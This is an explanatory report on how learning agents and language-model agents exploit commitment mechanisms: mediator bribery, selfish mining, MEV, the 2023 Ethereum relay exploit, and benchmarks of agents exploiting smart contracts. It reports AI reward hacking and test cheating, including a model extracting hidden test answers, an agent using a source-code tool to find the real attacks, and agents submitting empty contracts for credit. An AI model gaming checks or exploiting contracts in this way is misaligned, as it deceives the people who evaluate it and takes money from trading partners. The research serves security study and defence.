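Sometimes the agent's user does the gaming. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) considers users who tell their learning agents what they want and then let the agents play against each other many times. The agents are "regret-minimising", meaning each learns to do about as well as it could have done with any single fixed action. Users often gain by lying to their own agents about what they want.

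In one example, two firms sell the same product, and each firm's agent decides how much to produce. For illustration, we assume that each unit costs 50 cents to make, and that the price starts at $1 and falls by 10 cents for every 100 units the firms produce in total.

| Cost that firms A and B report to their agents | Units produced (A, B) | Price | Actual profits (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report the true 50 cents | 167, 167 | 66.7 cents | $27.78, $27.78 |
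| A reports 37.5 cents, B reports 50 cents | 250, 125 | 62.5 cents | $31.25, $15.63 |
| Both report 40 cents | 200, 200 | 60 cents | $20.00, $20.00 |

When A reports a false low cost, its agent produces more than would be most profitable for A if B's output stayed the same. But B's agent learns to produce less in response, which more than makes up for A's loss. The false report works as a commitment because it binds A's agent to produce more whatever B's agent does. B has the same incentive, so both report false costs and both earn less than if they had told the truth, as the last row shows. Their customers benefit from the lower price.

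Kolumbus and Nisan prove that a player can gain by misreporting even when it has one action that is best whatever the others do. This happens if the player could do better by committing first to a different action and has enough freedom in what it can report. In one of their examples, both users end up better off than they would with truthful reports.

These mathematical results are about users, and the agents faithfully pursue the goals they are given. But the same problem could affect contracts and mediators. Sun and colleagues expect users to misreport to mediators too, and point out that a fully credible commitment can still go wrong if its inputs don't reflect the true state of the world.

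Lying is harder when the other side learns from behaviour instead of reports. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) models a regulator who pays people to choose a sustainable option and works out from their choices how much each person needs to be paid. To get a larger payment, a person has to act like somebody who is harder to persuade, which means giving something up.

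Suppose a commuter would take the train for $2 a day and the regulator offers $3. A commuter who refuses for ten days gives up $1 a day, or $10 in total. If the regulator then raises the offer to $5, the commuter gains an extra $2 a day and recovers the loss in five days. An agent could use the same tactic on a trading partner that adjusts its offers, but it would be worthwhile only if the two expected to deal with each other for long enough to recover the loss.

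### Making waste in order to clean it

Agents can exploit a payment contract even if all its inputs are true. They can't break the payment contracts of Christoffersen and colleagues, which only change the agents' rewards, but they can still find ways to earn payments that nobody intended.

In the earlier Cleanup example, any payment between 0.5 and 1.5 apples for each piece of waste removed from the river left all four agents better off. Suppose the agents agree that the other three will together pay the cleaner 1.4 apples per piece. The cleaner spends 1 apple's worth of time on each piece and gets 0.5 apples as its share of the extra apples, so with the payment it gains 0.9 apples per piece.

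Now change the game, purely as a hypothetical, so that an agent can also dump waste into the river at a cost of 0.2 apples. An agent that dumps a piece and immediately removes it leaves the river exactly as it was, so no extra apples grow. It still collects the payment:

$$-0.2 - 1 + 1.4 = 0.2.$$

Each of the others pays about 0.47 apples and gains nothing. The agent would rather clean up existing waste, which earns it 0.9, but once the river is clean, it does better by making more waste and then cleaning that up. The payments are for real cleaning that the contract can verify, and the agent never breaks the contract.

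Dumping waste and then cleaning it up is profitable only if the payment for cleaning is above 1.2 apples, the combined cost of the two actions. A payment between 0.5 and 1.2 apples would still make honest cleaning worthwhile without making dumping profitable. But agents that learned to set payments in a game without dumping would have had no reason to keep them below 1.2.

A reinforcement learning agent could plausibly discover the trick by accident. If it already cleans whenever it sees waste, it only has to dump a piece once by chance to learn that dumping leads to another payment. This seems easier to learn than shifting income between tax periods, but it is a prediction rather than an experimental result.

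### What cheating on tests tells us

Current language models can find ways to get credit for work they haven't done. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. It tried to estimate the model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its results by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depended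 heavily on how it scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of the estimates a robust measure of the model's capabilities. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

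Cheating on tests is only indirect evidence about contracts between agents. In a test, the model has no partner who agreed to the terms, who loses money when it cheats, or who might refuse to deal with it again. A model might cheat on a test and still treat a partner fairly, or the reverse. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so we can't infer from its results how often the same model would cheat under a contract.

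Cheating on an evaluation is most similar to exploiting a contract when the contract itself relies on a test. Suppose one agent hires another to write a program, and an escrow service releases the payment once the program passes a set of hidden tests. An agent that extracts the expected answers and submits them would take the buyer's money for a program that doesn't work. It would need much the same skills that GPT-5.6 Sol used to cheat in METR's evaluation.

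## Do learning agents find attacks on the systems that enforce commitments?

Learning systems have found profitable attacks on enforcement systems, including at least one that was new at the time. They did so in simulations that researchers built for this purpose. Most of this work is about blockchains, where a smart contract is only as dependable as the operators who run it, and these operators have their own interests.

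### How a blockchain carries out a commitment

On Ethereum, the blockchain in most of these studies, a commitment takes effect in four steps:

1. A user sends out a transaction, such as an order to a smart contract, and offers a fee. The transaction usually waits in a public queue, where anybody can read it.
2. A block producer chooses some of the waiting transactions, puts them in order and publishes them together as a block.
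3. Computers across the network run the transactions one after another. Each starts from the balances and prices that the previous one left behind.
4. Other producers add their own blocks on top, which makes the earlier block harder to undo.

Bitcoin's block producers are "miners", who compete using computing power. Ethereum's have been "validators" since 2022, who put up a deposit that they can lose if they break the rules. In both systems, the code determines what a transaction does, but the block producer decides which transactions run just before and after it.

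The order of transactions matters on exchanges where a smart contract is the seller. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) describes exchanges that hold a reserve of tokens and raise the price after each purchase. Suppose the next token costs $10, and the price rises by $1 with every token bought and falls by $1 with every token sold. A user orders five tokens.

| What the block producer does | User pays | Producer's profit |
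|---|---|---|
| Only carries out the order | $60 | $0 |
| Buys five tokens first for $60, then sells them for $85 | $85 | $25 |
| Buys two tokens first for $21, then sells them for $31 | $70 | $10 |

The producer's profit equals the amount the user overpays, even though the contract worked as written. In the last row, the user's order cancels automatically if the total exceeds $70. This caps the overpayment, but the producer can read the limit and push the total up to $70. A limit of $60 would leave the producer nothing to take, but the order would then fail if any other buyer bought first.

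Daian and colleagues introduced the term "miner extractable value" for the profit that miners can take directly from smart contracts. It is now usually called maximal extractable value, or MEV. Extracting it doesn't always harm a user. If one person offers a token for 2 ether (Ethereum's currency) and another offers to pay 3, a trader can buy and resell it in a single transaction that cancels itself if either half fails. The trader gains 1 ether, minus fees, at almost no risk. In one case from 2018, the opportunity probably arose because somebody had mistakenly offered ten times the market price.

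Trading programs, or bots, compete for such opportunities by offering block producers higher fees. In one contest that Daian and colleagues recorded, a bot raised its bid by 15% within about 0.03 seconds, and its rival outbid it roughly 0.06 seconds later. Two bots competing for the same 1 ether may end up paying most of it to the block producer in fees. Daian and colleagues estimated that the simplest opportunities had brought in at least $6 million by 2019. *Eating sandwiches* (2023) cites an estimate of about $675 million for all MEV since 2020.

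These profits can also make the blockchain less reliable. If a past block contains enough value, miners may have an incentive to replace it with their own version and take the profit. A blockchain may therefore enforce large payments less reliably than small ones.

### What if the mediator takes bribes?

Sun and colleagues warn that cooperative AI research trusts mediators too readily. Their main example is the block producer, which counts as a mediator because it receives everyone's commitments and makes them binding. It can also simulate the outcome of each possible order and choose the most profitable one. In the program games described earlier, both sides could simulate each other, which helped them cooperate, but here only the mediator can run simulations.

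The risk of losing its reputation may not be enough to keep a mediator honest. Sun and colleagues cite the US government's antitrust case over Google's advertising auctions, where Google ran the market and had a long-term reputation to lose. They also worry about mediators that vouch for private information. Some learning methods require an agent to know the settings of its partner's neural network. A partner who wants to keep these private could show them only to a mediator. But the mediator could accept a bribe to confirm false settings, and no single agent could prove that the mediator had lied.

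Their traffic-light example shows how much a bribe can be worth. Two drivers, A and B, approach a crossing, and each can go fast, proceed with caution or stop. A mediator picks one of four signals at random and shows it to both drivers.

| Signal | Probability | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goes fast, B stops | 1/3 | 7 | 2 |
| B goes fast, A stops | 1/3 | 2 | 7 |
| A proceeds with caution, B stops | 1/6 | 6 | 2 |
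| B proceeds with caution, A stops | 1/6 | 2 | 6 |

If both drivers obey, A can expect

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(7) + \tfrac{1}{3}(2) + \tfrac{1}{6}(6) + \tfrac{1}{6}(2) \approx 4.33.$$

If A bribes the mediator to show the first signal, A gets 7 points for certain. That is 2.67 more than A would otherwise expect, so A gains from any bribe below that amount. Sun and colleagues estimate that the mediator could make about 2 points each time. B's expected score falls from 4.33 to 2. The drivers' combined score rises from 8.67 to 9, so anyone monitoring only the total would see nothing wrong.

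B would also have trouble proving it. An honest mediator sends the first signal a third of the time, so B can't tell from a single crossing whether the signal was sold. If the mediator sells one signal in ten and picks the rest honestly, the first signal appears 40% of the time. Even over 100 crossings, an honest mediator would have about a one in ten chance of sending it 40 times or more.

Drivers can also cheat without the mediator's help. When A's signal is caution and B stops, A would get 7 instead of 6 by going fast. Sun and colleagues suggest that the drivers could commit to losing more than 1 point if they disobey. This would make them follow the signals, but it wouldn't stop the mediator from selling signals. The mediator would need its own deposit. If each sale had a one in ten chance of being caught, that deposit would have to be about 27 points to make a bribe of 2.67 unattractive.

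### Can a learner discover these attacks?

*SquirRL* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) used reinforcement learning to look for ways to cheat the reward systems that are supposed to keep block producers honest. Its main test was "selfish mining", an already known attack on Bitcoin.

Bitcoin pays miners for each block that enters the permanent record. A miner with 40% of the network's computing power makes about 40% of the blocks, and gets about 40% of the rewards if it follows the rules. A selfish miner delays publishing some of its blocks, so that others waste work on blocks the network later discards. Suppose the selfish miner makes 40 blocks and loses 5 of them, while the others make 60 and lose 30. The selfish miner then has 35 of the 65 surviving blocks, or 54%. Bitcoin periodically adjusts mining difficulty to keep blocks coming at a steady rate, so a larger share eventually means more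 money.

The learner could publish its blocks, hold them back or abandon them, and its reward depended on how many blocks entered the record. With less than 25% of the computing power, it learned to mine honestly. With more than 25%, it learned a form of selfish mining that came within 1% of the best possible result calculated by earlier researchers. Both findings match the theory for a network in which half of the honest miners side with the attacker in a tie. The researchers had not shown the learner how to attack, but they had given it exactly the actions that the attack requires.

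Hou and colleagues then tested the learner on records of how the total computing power of four cryptocurrencies changed in autumn 2019. The simulated attacker started with 40% of the power. On the Bitcoin data, it got 58.5% of the rewards, 47% more than the 39.8% from honest mining. The calculated strategy got 56.6%, a difference within the margin of error.

Competition may make selfish mining less profitable. When Hou and colleagues trained three learners against each other, none did better than it would have by mining honestly, even though the researchers gave them a bonus for holding back blocks during part of the training. In one run, a learner that became more aggressive lost money and soon went back to honest mining, but each learner in that run had only 17% of the computing power, too little for even a lone attacker to profit from selfish mining. The researchers say their results suggest,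 but do not prove, that honest mining is an equilibrium with three or more such agents.

The simulation's timing also affected the results. In the first version of the game with several attackers, each attacker saw the honest miners' move before making its own, yet could end up worse off than an honest miner. Hou and colleagues use a voting game to show how extra information can hurt a player when another player has it too. A, B and C vote between two options, and C gets one point for each vote for the winning option. A votes at random. If B and C can see A's vote and B always votes the opposite way, C gets 2 points. If nobody can see A's vote, all three agree a quarter of the time, and C averages 2.25 points.

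### A penalty turned against honest voters

The learner's most original discovery concerned Casper FFG, a voting system that Ethereum was planning at the time. Voters put up deposits and vote on which version of the record should become final. They earn interest if the version they vote for wins and lose part of their deposit if a competing version wins. Earlier researchers had proved that honest voting was an equilibrium in Casper FFG when the system was considered on its own.

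Hou and colleagues gave their learner both mining power and votes in a simplified version of the system. It learned to time the release of its blocks so that some honest voters ended up on the losing side and were penalized for voting wrongly. This raised the learner's share of the voting rewards by up to 30% compared with honest play. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had described an attack that combined mining and voting in this way.

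The proof was correct for voting alone, but it didn't consider a voter who could also mine. Side contracts cause the same kind of problem for escrow contracts that are safe on their own. The attack could also do lasting damage, because honest voters who keep losing money may leave, which would give the attacker a larger share of the votes. Ethereum no longer uses mining, so an attacker can no longer combine voting with mining there.

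This is probably the clearest example of a learning system finding a new way to exploit a mechanism that enforces commitments. But the researchers had to build the simulation, choose the learner's possible actions and decide what information it would get. They expect the simulation to take most of the work in using their method, and they warn that a failed search doesn't show that a system is safe.

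### Large fees and willing accomplices

The 25% threshold for selfish mining assumes that every block is worth the same, but users sometimes pay exceptionally high fees, which make some blocks worth more. In *WeRLman*, Bar-Zur, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2022) trained a learner for this case, using a method inspired by the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero. They found that varying fees make cheating worthwhile for smaller miners.

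A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose an ordinary block is worth 1, and a miner with 20% of the computing power sees a rival publish a block worth $V$. To replace it, the miner must make two blocks before anyone else makes one, which happens 4% of the time. An attempt lasts for 1.2 blocks on average, and the miner could have earned 0.24 in that time by mining honestly. The attempt is worthwhile if

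$$0.04(V + 1) > 0.24, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad V > 5.$$

Fees will matter more on Bitcoin in future because the fixed payment for each block halves about every four years.

*Deep Bribe* (Bar-Zur, Dori and colleagues, 2023) studied miners who usually follow the rules but will break them for money if outsiders can't tell. The learning agent found that it could earn more by bribing these "petty-compliant" miners. The table combines the results of both studies.

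| Assumption | Share of computing power above which cheating pays |
|---|---|
| All blocks worth the same, other miners honest | 25% |
| Bitcoin's past fees, with the fixed payment expected 10 years later | 20% |
| The same, 20 years later | 17% |
| The same, 30 years later | 12% |
| Ethereum's fees around 2022 | 17% |
| Half of the other miners petty-compliant | 21% |
| Three quarters of the other miners petty-compliant | 19% |

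The thresholds for varying fees are upper limits, since a better learner might find an attack that works with less computing power. They are already below the usual size of large miners, according to Bar-Zur and colleagues' 2022 study. But they depend on assumptions about fees decades ahead, and the model leaves out possible reasons not to cheat, such as the risk that an attack could become public and lower the value of the coins the miner had earned.

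Sarenche, Nikova and Preneel (2025) designed another way to bribe petty-compliant miners and showed that it can be more profitable than selfish mining for small groups. They devised this attack themselves, so it isn't evidence about what learners discover. *Survey on Strategic Mining in Blockchain* (2025) also covers studies that used reinforcement learning to approximate the best attacks on systems where influence depends on deposits instead of computing power, as it does in today's Ethereum.

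### Finding MEV in real contracts

The learners described so far played simplified games. Babel, Javaheripi and colleagues (2023) built a system called Lanturn that searched for MEV in the real code of four popular trading and lending services, using historical data. It could reorder users' transactions and insert new ones. It tried sequences of transactions and learned from how much profit they made, without any special knowledge of how the contracts worked.

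Lanturn rediscovered well-known strategies and found some that nobody had documented. It consistently found more value than bots and other traders had actually taken. This is a tougher comparison than honest play, since an honest block producer would have taken nothing. But Lanturn searched past data, while a working bot has to act within seconds and compete with others, so part of its advantage may have come from having more time.

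Lanturn's simulation ran the contracts' real machine code, so the transactions it found could have run unchanged on the blockchain. This makes its results more realistic evidence than SquirRL's, because SquirRL needed a person to first turn the system into a simple game. Lanturn searched for profitable ways to combine contracts, which can exist even when the contracts have no mistakes. Other learning tools look for faulty code. *Capturing Monetarily Exploitable Vulnerability in Smart Contracts via Auditor Knowledge-Learning Fuzzing* (Cai, 2026) reports one that found 220 previously unknown flaws.

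In all these studies, the learner's only goal was profit, and the researchers wanted to know what attacks it would find. None tested whether an agent that uses a blockchain to cooperate would start attacking it. Many such agents would lack the opportunity, because an agent that only sends transactions can't choose their order. It could still pay someone who can, as A did in the traffic-light example.

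### The relay incident of April 2023

People have already profitably attacked part of Ethereum's enforcement system. Many validators let specialists assemble their blocks and use an intermediary called a relay, which keeps a block's contents secret until the validator has signed a commitment to publish it unchanged. The relay is a mediator that relies on a commitment mechanism to protect traders from the validator, which could otherwise look at their trades and use them for its own profit.

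In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, who ran a validator, placed eight trades as bait for bots that made money by buying ahead of other people's orders and selling afterwards, as the block producer did in the token example. The brothers gave the relay an invalid commitment, which it failed to check properly, so they saw the bots' trades early. They then published a different block in which they profited at the bots' expense. Sun and colleagues put the loss at $20 million, while UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in $25M Ethereum case* (2026) gives about $25 million.

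According to Protos' *$25 million Ethereum MEV exploit puts ‘Code Is Law’ on trial*, the brothers' validator paid a penalty of about 1 ether, then worth $1,800. If the gain was $25 million, it was almost 14,000 times the penalty. Ethereum also excluded the validator, but the honest income it gave up was tiny compared with that gain. Sun and colleagues use the incident to show the weakness of systems that let participants act first and punish cheating afterwards. A penalty high enough for ordinary blocks may be far too low for an exceptionally valuable one, as Bar-Zur and colleagues' learner also showed with fees.

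SquirRL's learner could not have found this attack, because it could delay a block but not submit an invalid commitment. The brothers had no fixed list of actions. They looked for something the system's designers had failed to check, then worked out how to make money from it. An AI agent that can write and run its own code would have similar freedom.

US prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud and with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering. The defence argued that the brothers had outsmarted predatory bots in a system governed by economic incentives. The first trial ended without a verdict in November 2025 because the jury could not agree. On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both men of all charges.

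Clarke found that the prosecution had not proved the kind of false statement that fraud requires. The bait trades contained no promise to the bots, and the false parts of the commitment did not affect what the relay did, because it never checked them. Protos' *Code is Law* reports that she called Ethereum a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". She accepted that the brothers may have defeated the purpose of the relay software, and did not rule on whether their behaviour was moral or broke other laws. BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum*, a German report, adds that in her view even despicable conduct is not necessarily fraud.

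The relay's failure to check the commitment therefore helped the brothers twice, first by giving them access to the trades and later in court. Traders who use an automated enforcement system without written terms can't assume that criminal law will protect them when somebody defeats the system's purpose. If the system had published terms banning this conduct, and validators had agreed to them, prosecutors might have been able to point to a false promise.

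## Can AI agents find flaws in smart contract code?

The Peraire-Bueno brothers profited because a relay failed to check something it should have checked. A smart contract's code can have the same kind of gap. A court can consider what the parties to a contract meant, but a blockchain runs the code exactly as written, mistakes included. The code's authors usually can't correct it later or reverse the payments.

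Even a rounding rule can contain a flaw. Suppose a savings pool has 1,000 shares worth $1.50 each, and its contract rounds each payout up to a whole dollar. A member who cashes in 100 shares together gets the correct $150, but one who cashes them in one at a time gets $2 for each, or $200 in total. The extra $50 comes out of the other members' savings. Rounding down would protect the pool, because splitting a withdrawal would then cost the member money.

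Mistakes like this can be expensive. In November 2025, according to Xiao, Killian and colleagues, an attacker took over $120 million from the exchange Balancer because its code rounded in the wrong direction. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 541 past attacks by the underlying mistake. Errors in a contract's own arithmetic or record-keeping caused 32%, and reliance on a price that an attacker could distort caused 23%. Another 18% came from missing permission checks, which let anyone do things that only certain people should have been able to do.

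### Tests on simulated blockchains

Researchers have tested whether language-model agents can find flaws in smart contract code and profit from them. The agents attack contracts on a private, simulated blockchain, so they can't take anybody's money.

*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) presents A1, a system that can use any language model. The model reads a contract's code and current state, then writes an attack. A1 runs the attack on a copy of the blockchain from before the real attack and gives the model the result, including whether the attack made a profit and what went wrong. The model gets up to five attempts per run. The best of six models, OpenAI's o3-pro, succeeded in 54% of its runs at an average cost of $3.59. The cheapest models cost a few cents per run and succeeded about 15% to 18% of the time.

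In December 2025, Xiao and colleagues, working with Anthropic, released SCONE-bench, a larger test of the same kind. Each model got up to eight tries at each contract, with an hour per try.

EVMbench, which OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released in February 2026, also tests defence. Its three tasks are to find, repair and exploit flaws (Help Net Security, *Open-source benchmark EVMbench tests how well AI agents handle smart contract exploits*, 2026). It uses 120 flaws that professional auditors had reported in 40 audits, mostly in open competitions. Only 24 of these are in the exploit task, according to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026). EVMbench's result in the table comes from The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*.

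| Test | What the agents attacked | Share exploited | Simulated takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gervais and Zhou's A1 | 36 past incidents | 72%, by at least one of six models | $9.33 million |
| Xiao and colleagues' SCONE-bench | 405 contracts that attackers had exploited | 51%, by at least one of ten models | $550.1 million |
| EVMbench, as reported by The Decoder | 24 flaws from audits | 72%, by the best model | Scored by share of funds drained |

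The flaws in the table were all public by the time of the tests. To look for unknown ones, Xiao and colleagues had agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 search 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws, again in simulation. Both agents found the same two flaws. In one contract, a function that was supposed to estimate a user's rewards also credited tokens to whoever called it. The other contract didn't check who was entitled to withdraw certain fees.

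The two flaws were worth $3,694 in simulation. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, which would have left a profit of $218.

### Were the agents remembering old attacks?

People publish detailed accounts of major attacks, often with working code, and models may have been trained on them. Gervais and Zhou checked for this by removing all the functions from eight contracts and asking the models what the flaw was. A model that can name the flaw without seeing the code has probably memorized it. At least one model confidently named the flaw for three of the eight. One of the three was Uranium, which accounted for $8.59 million of A1's simulated total of $9.33 million. Most of that total may therefore come from an attack the models had memorized, though the test doesn't prove that they needed to memorize it to succeed.

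A better check is to use only attacks that happened after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Xiao and colleagues tested three models this way. Together, the models exploited 19 of 34 contracts (56%), for $4.6 million. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, exploited 13 of the 20 contracts attacked after its own cutoff (65%). These rates are no lower than the 51% for the whole set, so memory is unlikely to explain most of the success.

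Huang and colleagues did find that Claude Opus 4.7 identified fewer flaws in newer incidents, with 36% for older ones but only 21% for those from 2025 onwards. Its exploitation score fell less, from 45% to 39%, perhaps because remembering a description of an attack helps more with naming the flaw than with writing working code. The real drop may be larger, because some incidents counted as new may have been in the model's training data. Huang and colleagues treat every incident since the start of 2025 as new to the models, but Xiao and colleagues give June 2025 as the cutoff for Opus 4.5, an earlier model.

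Agents can also look up the answer during the test. For *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, researchers at the venture capital investor a16z crypto gave a GPT-5.4 agent 20 past incidents in which attackers had manipulated prices. The agent wrote a profitable attack for 10 of them, but the researchers then discovered that it had used a tool meant for reading source code to find the real attacks and work from them. After they blocked this, the agent succeeded in only 2 of the 20 cases, according to MPost's *When AI Agent Finds The Bug But Can't Break The System*.

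Written guidance on how such attacks work raised the agent's success rate to 70%. But the researchers based the guidance on the same 20 incidents, so the agent might do much worse on new ones.

### Would the simulated profits be real?

Totals such as $550.1 million overstate what an attacker could have earned. The researchers chose contracts they knew had flaws, but a real attacker would also have to pay to search many sound contracts. The totals also depend on a few large cases. In SCONE-bench, two contracts account for 92% of the value that models took from contracts attacked after the models' knowledge cutoffs.

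Xiao and colleagues also started each simulated agent with a million units of the blockchain's currency, which on Ethereum would have been worth $1.8 billion at the April 2023 price. A real attacker with less money can sometimes use a flash loan, which the borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. Real attackers may also face competition from bots that watch the public queue of pending transactions, which could copy a profitable attack and pay to go first.

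The search of 2,849 contracts gives a better idea of the profit because it includes the cost of failures. It also allows a rare comparison between a simulated theft and a real one. In simulation, the agents used the missing check on fee withdrawals to take about $1,200. Four days after they found the flaw, somebody independently used it to take about $1,000 from the same contract. A well-meaning hacker rescued the money in the other contract and returned it to its owners.

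GPT-5 found two flaws in 2,849 contracts, at a cost of about $1,740 per flaw. At that rate, an attacker would lose money searching escrow contracts written separately for each $50 purchase. But if a marketplace used the same code for 1,000 such purchases at a time, one flaw could put $50,000 at risk. Agents can already exploit the same flaw in several places. On one SCONE-bench problem, Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million and GPT-5 took $1.12 million, because Opus looked for other places where the same flaw applied.

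### How fast have newer models improved?

In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (May 2026), Cheng, Lucas and colleagues repeated SCONE-bench with 12 attacks reported after 1 January 2026, which is later than every model's cutoff. They work at Anthropic and tested only its models. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts within eight tries and took $35 million in simulation, $15 million more than the next-best model. In the original test, models from a year before Opus 4.5 had exploited only 2% of the post-cutoff contracts.

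Cheng and colleagues estimate that simulated takings doubled every 1.1 months for models released before Opus 4.5, and every 0.7 months for models released since. The faster rate can't continue for long, because takings would grow from $35 million to over $100 billion in about eight months, and all smart contracts together hold just over $100 billion, according to The Decoder. The benchmark will reach its limit sooner, since Mythos Preview has already exploited every contract in it.

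Money is also a noisy measure of skill. In Huang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 captured almost the same average share of the original attackers' profits, 43% and 44%. But GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million in total and GPT-5.4 took $25.3 million, presumably because GPT-5.5 did better on a few valuable contracts. GPT-5.2's average share was 18%, so agents have clearly become better at exploiting contracts, but probably not as fast as the dollar totals suggest.

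Attacks are also becoming cheaper. GPT-5.5 cost $2.39 per contract in this test, and DeepSeek V4 Pro captured 37% of the original profits for $0.37 per contract. The task was easier than a real attack in one respect, because the researchers told the agents which function was faulty and what type of flaw it had.

Peng and colleagues, by contrast, gave five agents 22 incidents from after mid-February 2026, and none of their 110 attempts produced a profitable attack. The agents had up to six hours for each incident but no hints, and they had to arrange the tokens for the attack themselves. They often failed to understand how several contracts worked together, or gave up after a few failed transactions.

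Peng and colleagues' zero is hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview's perfect score. Mythos Preview is stronger than the models they tested, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.5 had already exploited 65% of the newer SCONE-bench contracts. The million tokens and the eight tries probably made a large difference. The zero is therefore evidence that agents in early 2026 were unreliable under harder conditions, but not that they were incapable of real attacks.

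### Finding and repairing flaws before deployment

The same skills can help developers. The following table shows the best agent's score on each EVMbench task and GPT-5.5's scores on CyberChainBench.

| Task | EVMbench, as reported by The Decoder | GPT-5.5, as tested by Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 45.6% | 37.5% |
| Exploit it | 72% | 43.7% |
| Repair it | 41.5% | 23.4% |

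A developer needs to find every flaw in a contract, because an attacker needs only one. If a contract has three flaws and an agent has an independent 45.6% chance of finding each, it finds all three less than 10% of the time.

Agents find some flaws much more easily than others. When Peng and colleagues tested agents on 22 recent incidents, all or nearly all the agents found six of the flaws, and no agent found four others. The six typically involved a clear mistake in a single function. The harder flaws usually depended on how several contracts interact, or on assumptions in one contract about another. Peng and colleagues recommend using agents for a first check, followed by human auditors. One of the researchers works for BlockSec, a blockchain security company, so they may have an interest in this conclusion, but their results support it.

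The scores also don't include a penalty for false alarms. If an agent reports 20 problems and 3 are real, it gets full credit for the 3, even though somebody has to investigate the other 17. But an agent gets no credit for finding a real flaw that the original auditors missed.

On EVMbench, hints raised agents' repair rate from 39% to 94%, which suggests that agents can fix most flaws once they know where to look. But on Huang and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.5 repaired only 23.4% of the flaws, even though the researchers told agents which function was faulty and showed them the original attack.

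One reason may be that Huang and colleagues checked each repair against real past transactions, all of which still had to work. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 98.9% of the attacks, but mostly by breaking the contract for ordinary users. In only 1.1% of cases did its repair both block the attack and keep the contract working. Developers who rely on an agent's repairs would therefore need thorough tests of normal use.

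Agents would also need to check a contract for flaws before deploying it, because the code often can't be replaced afterwards. Only 153 of the 541 contracts that Huang and colleagues collected (28%) had a design that lets the owner replace the code later.

Gervais and Zhou worry that attackers can afford to search more contracts than defenders can. Suppose that a fraction $\rho$ of contracts have a flaw worth $V$, each search costs $c$, and an attacker and a defender are equally likely to find it first. The attacker takes everything, so its expected profit per search is

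$$\frac{\rho V}{2} - c.$$

With $\rho$ at 0.1% and $c$ at $3, the attacker breaks even when a flaw is worth $6,000. A defender who earns 10% of a flaw's value for reporting it breaks even only when the flaw is worth $60,000.

This comparison applies to outsiders who search for flaws to earn rewards. Developers who check their own contract could protect its full value, not just 10%, and they can start before anyone else sees the code. The calculation therefore supports checking contracts before release, or paying higher rewards, more than it supports expecting attackers to win.

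### Being able to attack and choosing to

The researchers told the agents in these tests to find flaws, and in the exploit tasks to profit from them. Huang and colleagues also arranged for model developers to switch off safety filters where they could, to measure the models' full ability. The results show what an agent can do for an owner who wants to steal, but not what it would do if its owner had only asked it to buy something through a contract that happened to have a flaw.

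Researchers could test whether agents look for flaws and exploit them unprompted by giving them an ordinary job that involves a flawed contract, without mentioning flaws. Agents might miss the flaw, or they might notice it and then report it, ignore it or use it. The researchers could also vary how strongly the instructions emphasise profit. An agent able to exploit a contract might still never look for a flaw, since searching costs money and most contracts have nothing to find.

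The tests contain a few signs of unprompted behaviour. The GPT-5.4 agent looked up the real attacks without being told to. An early version of CyberChainBench gave partial credit for any attack program that compiled, and some agents got it by submitting empty contracts. Like the cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol, these shortcuts are only indirect evidence of how an agent would treat a trading partner.

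An agent might profit from some flaws without looking for them. The reward estimator that credited tokens to its caller would have paid an agent that used it only to get an estimate. A reinforcement learning agent trained on such a contract could learn to keep requesting estimates, just as other agents learned to time their income to avoid tax. A language-model agent might notice that its balance had gone up without explanation, and only then would it have to choose whether to request another estimate.

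## Can commitment mechanisms be made to resist exploitation?

Designers can't count on an agent to pass up free tokens, but they can make exploits rarer or less profitable. The four kinds of exploit need different defences, and each defence has drawbacks.

| Exploit | Main defences | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Taking nearly all the surplus | A veto for every party, caps on payments, a fair draw for the right to propose | Caps can block good deals |
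| Breaking an agreement | Deposits, or software that blocks the breach | Money tied up, honest agents penalised by mistake, work to write formal terms |
| Following the wording but not the purpose | A judge who fills gaps, weaker rewards for what is easy to measure | Slower and less predictable decisions |
| Attacking the enforcement system | Sealed messages, secure hardware, cryptographic proofs | Delay, trust in hardware makers, heavy computation |

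### Limiting one-sided terms

A veto protects each party from a deal that leaves it worse off, but it doesn't stop the proposer from taking the whole surplus. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest capping payments, which would limit the proposer's share but can also block useful deals.

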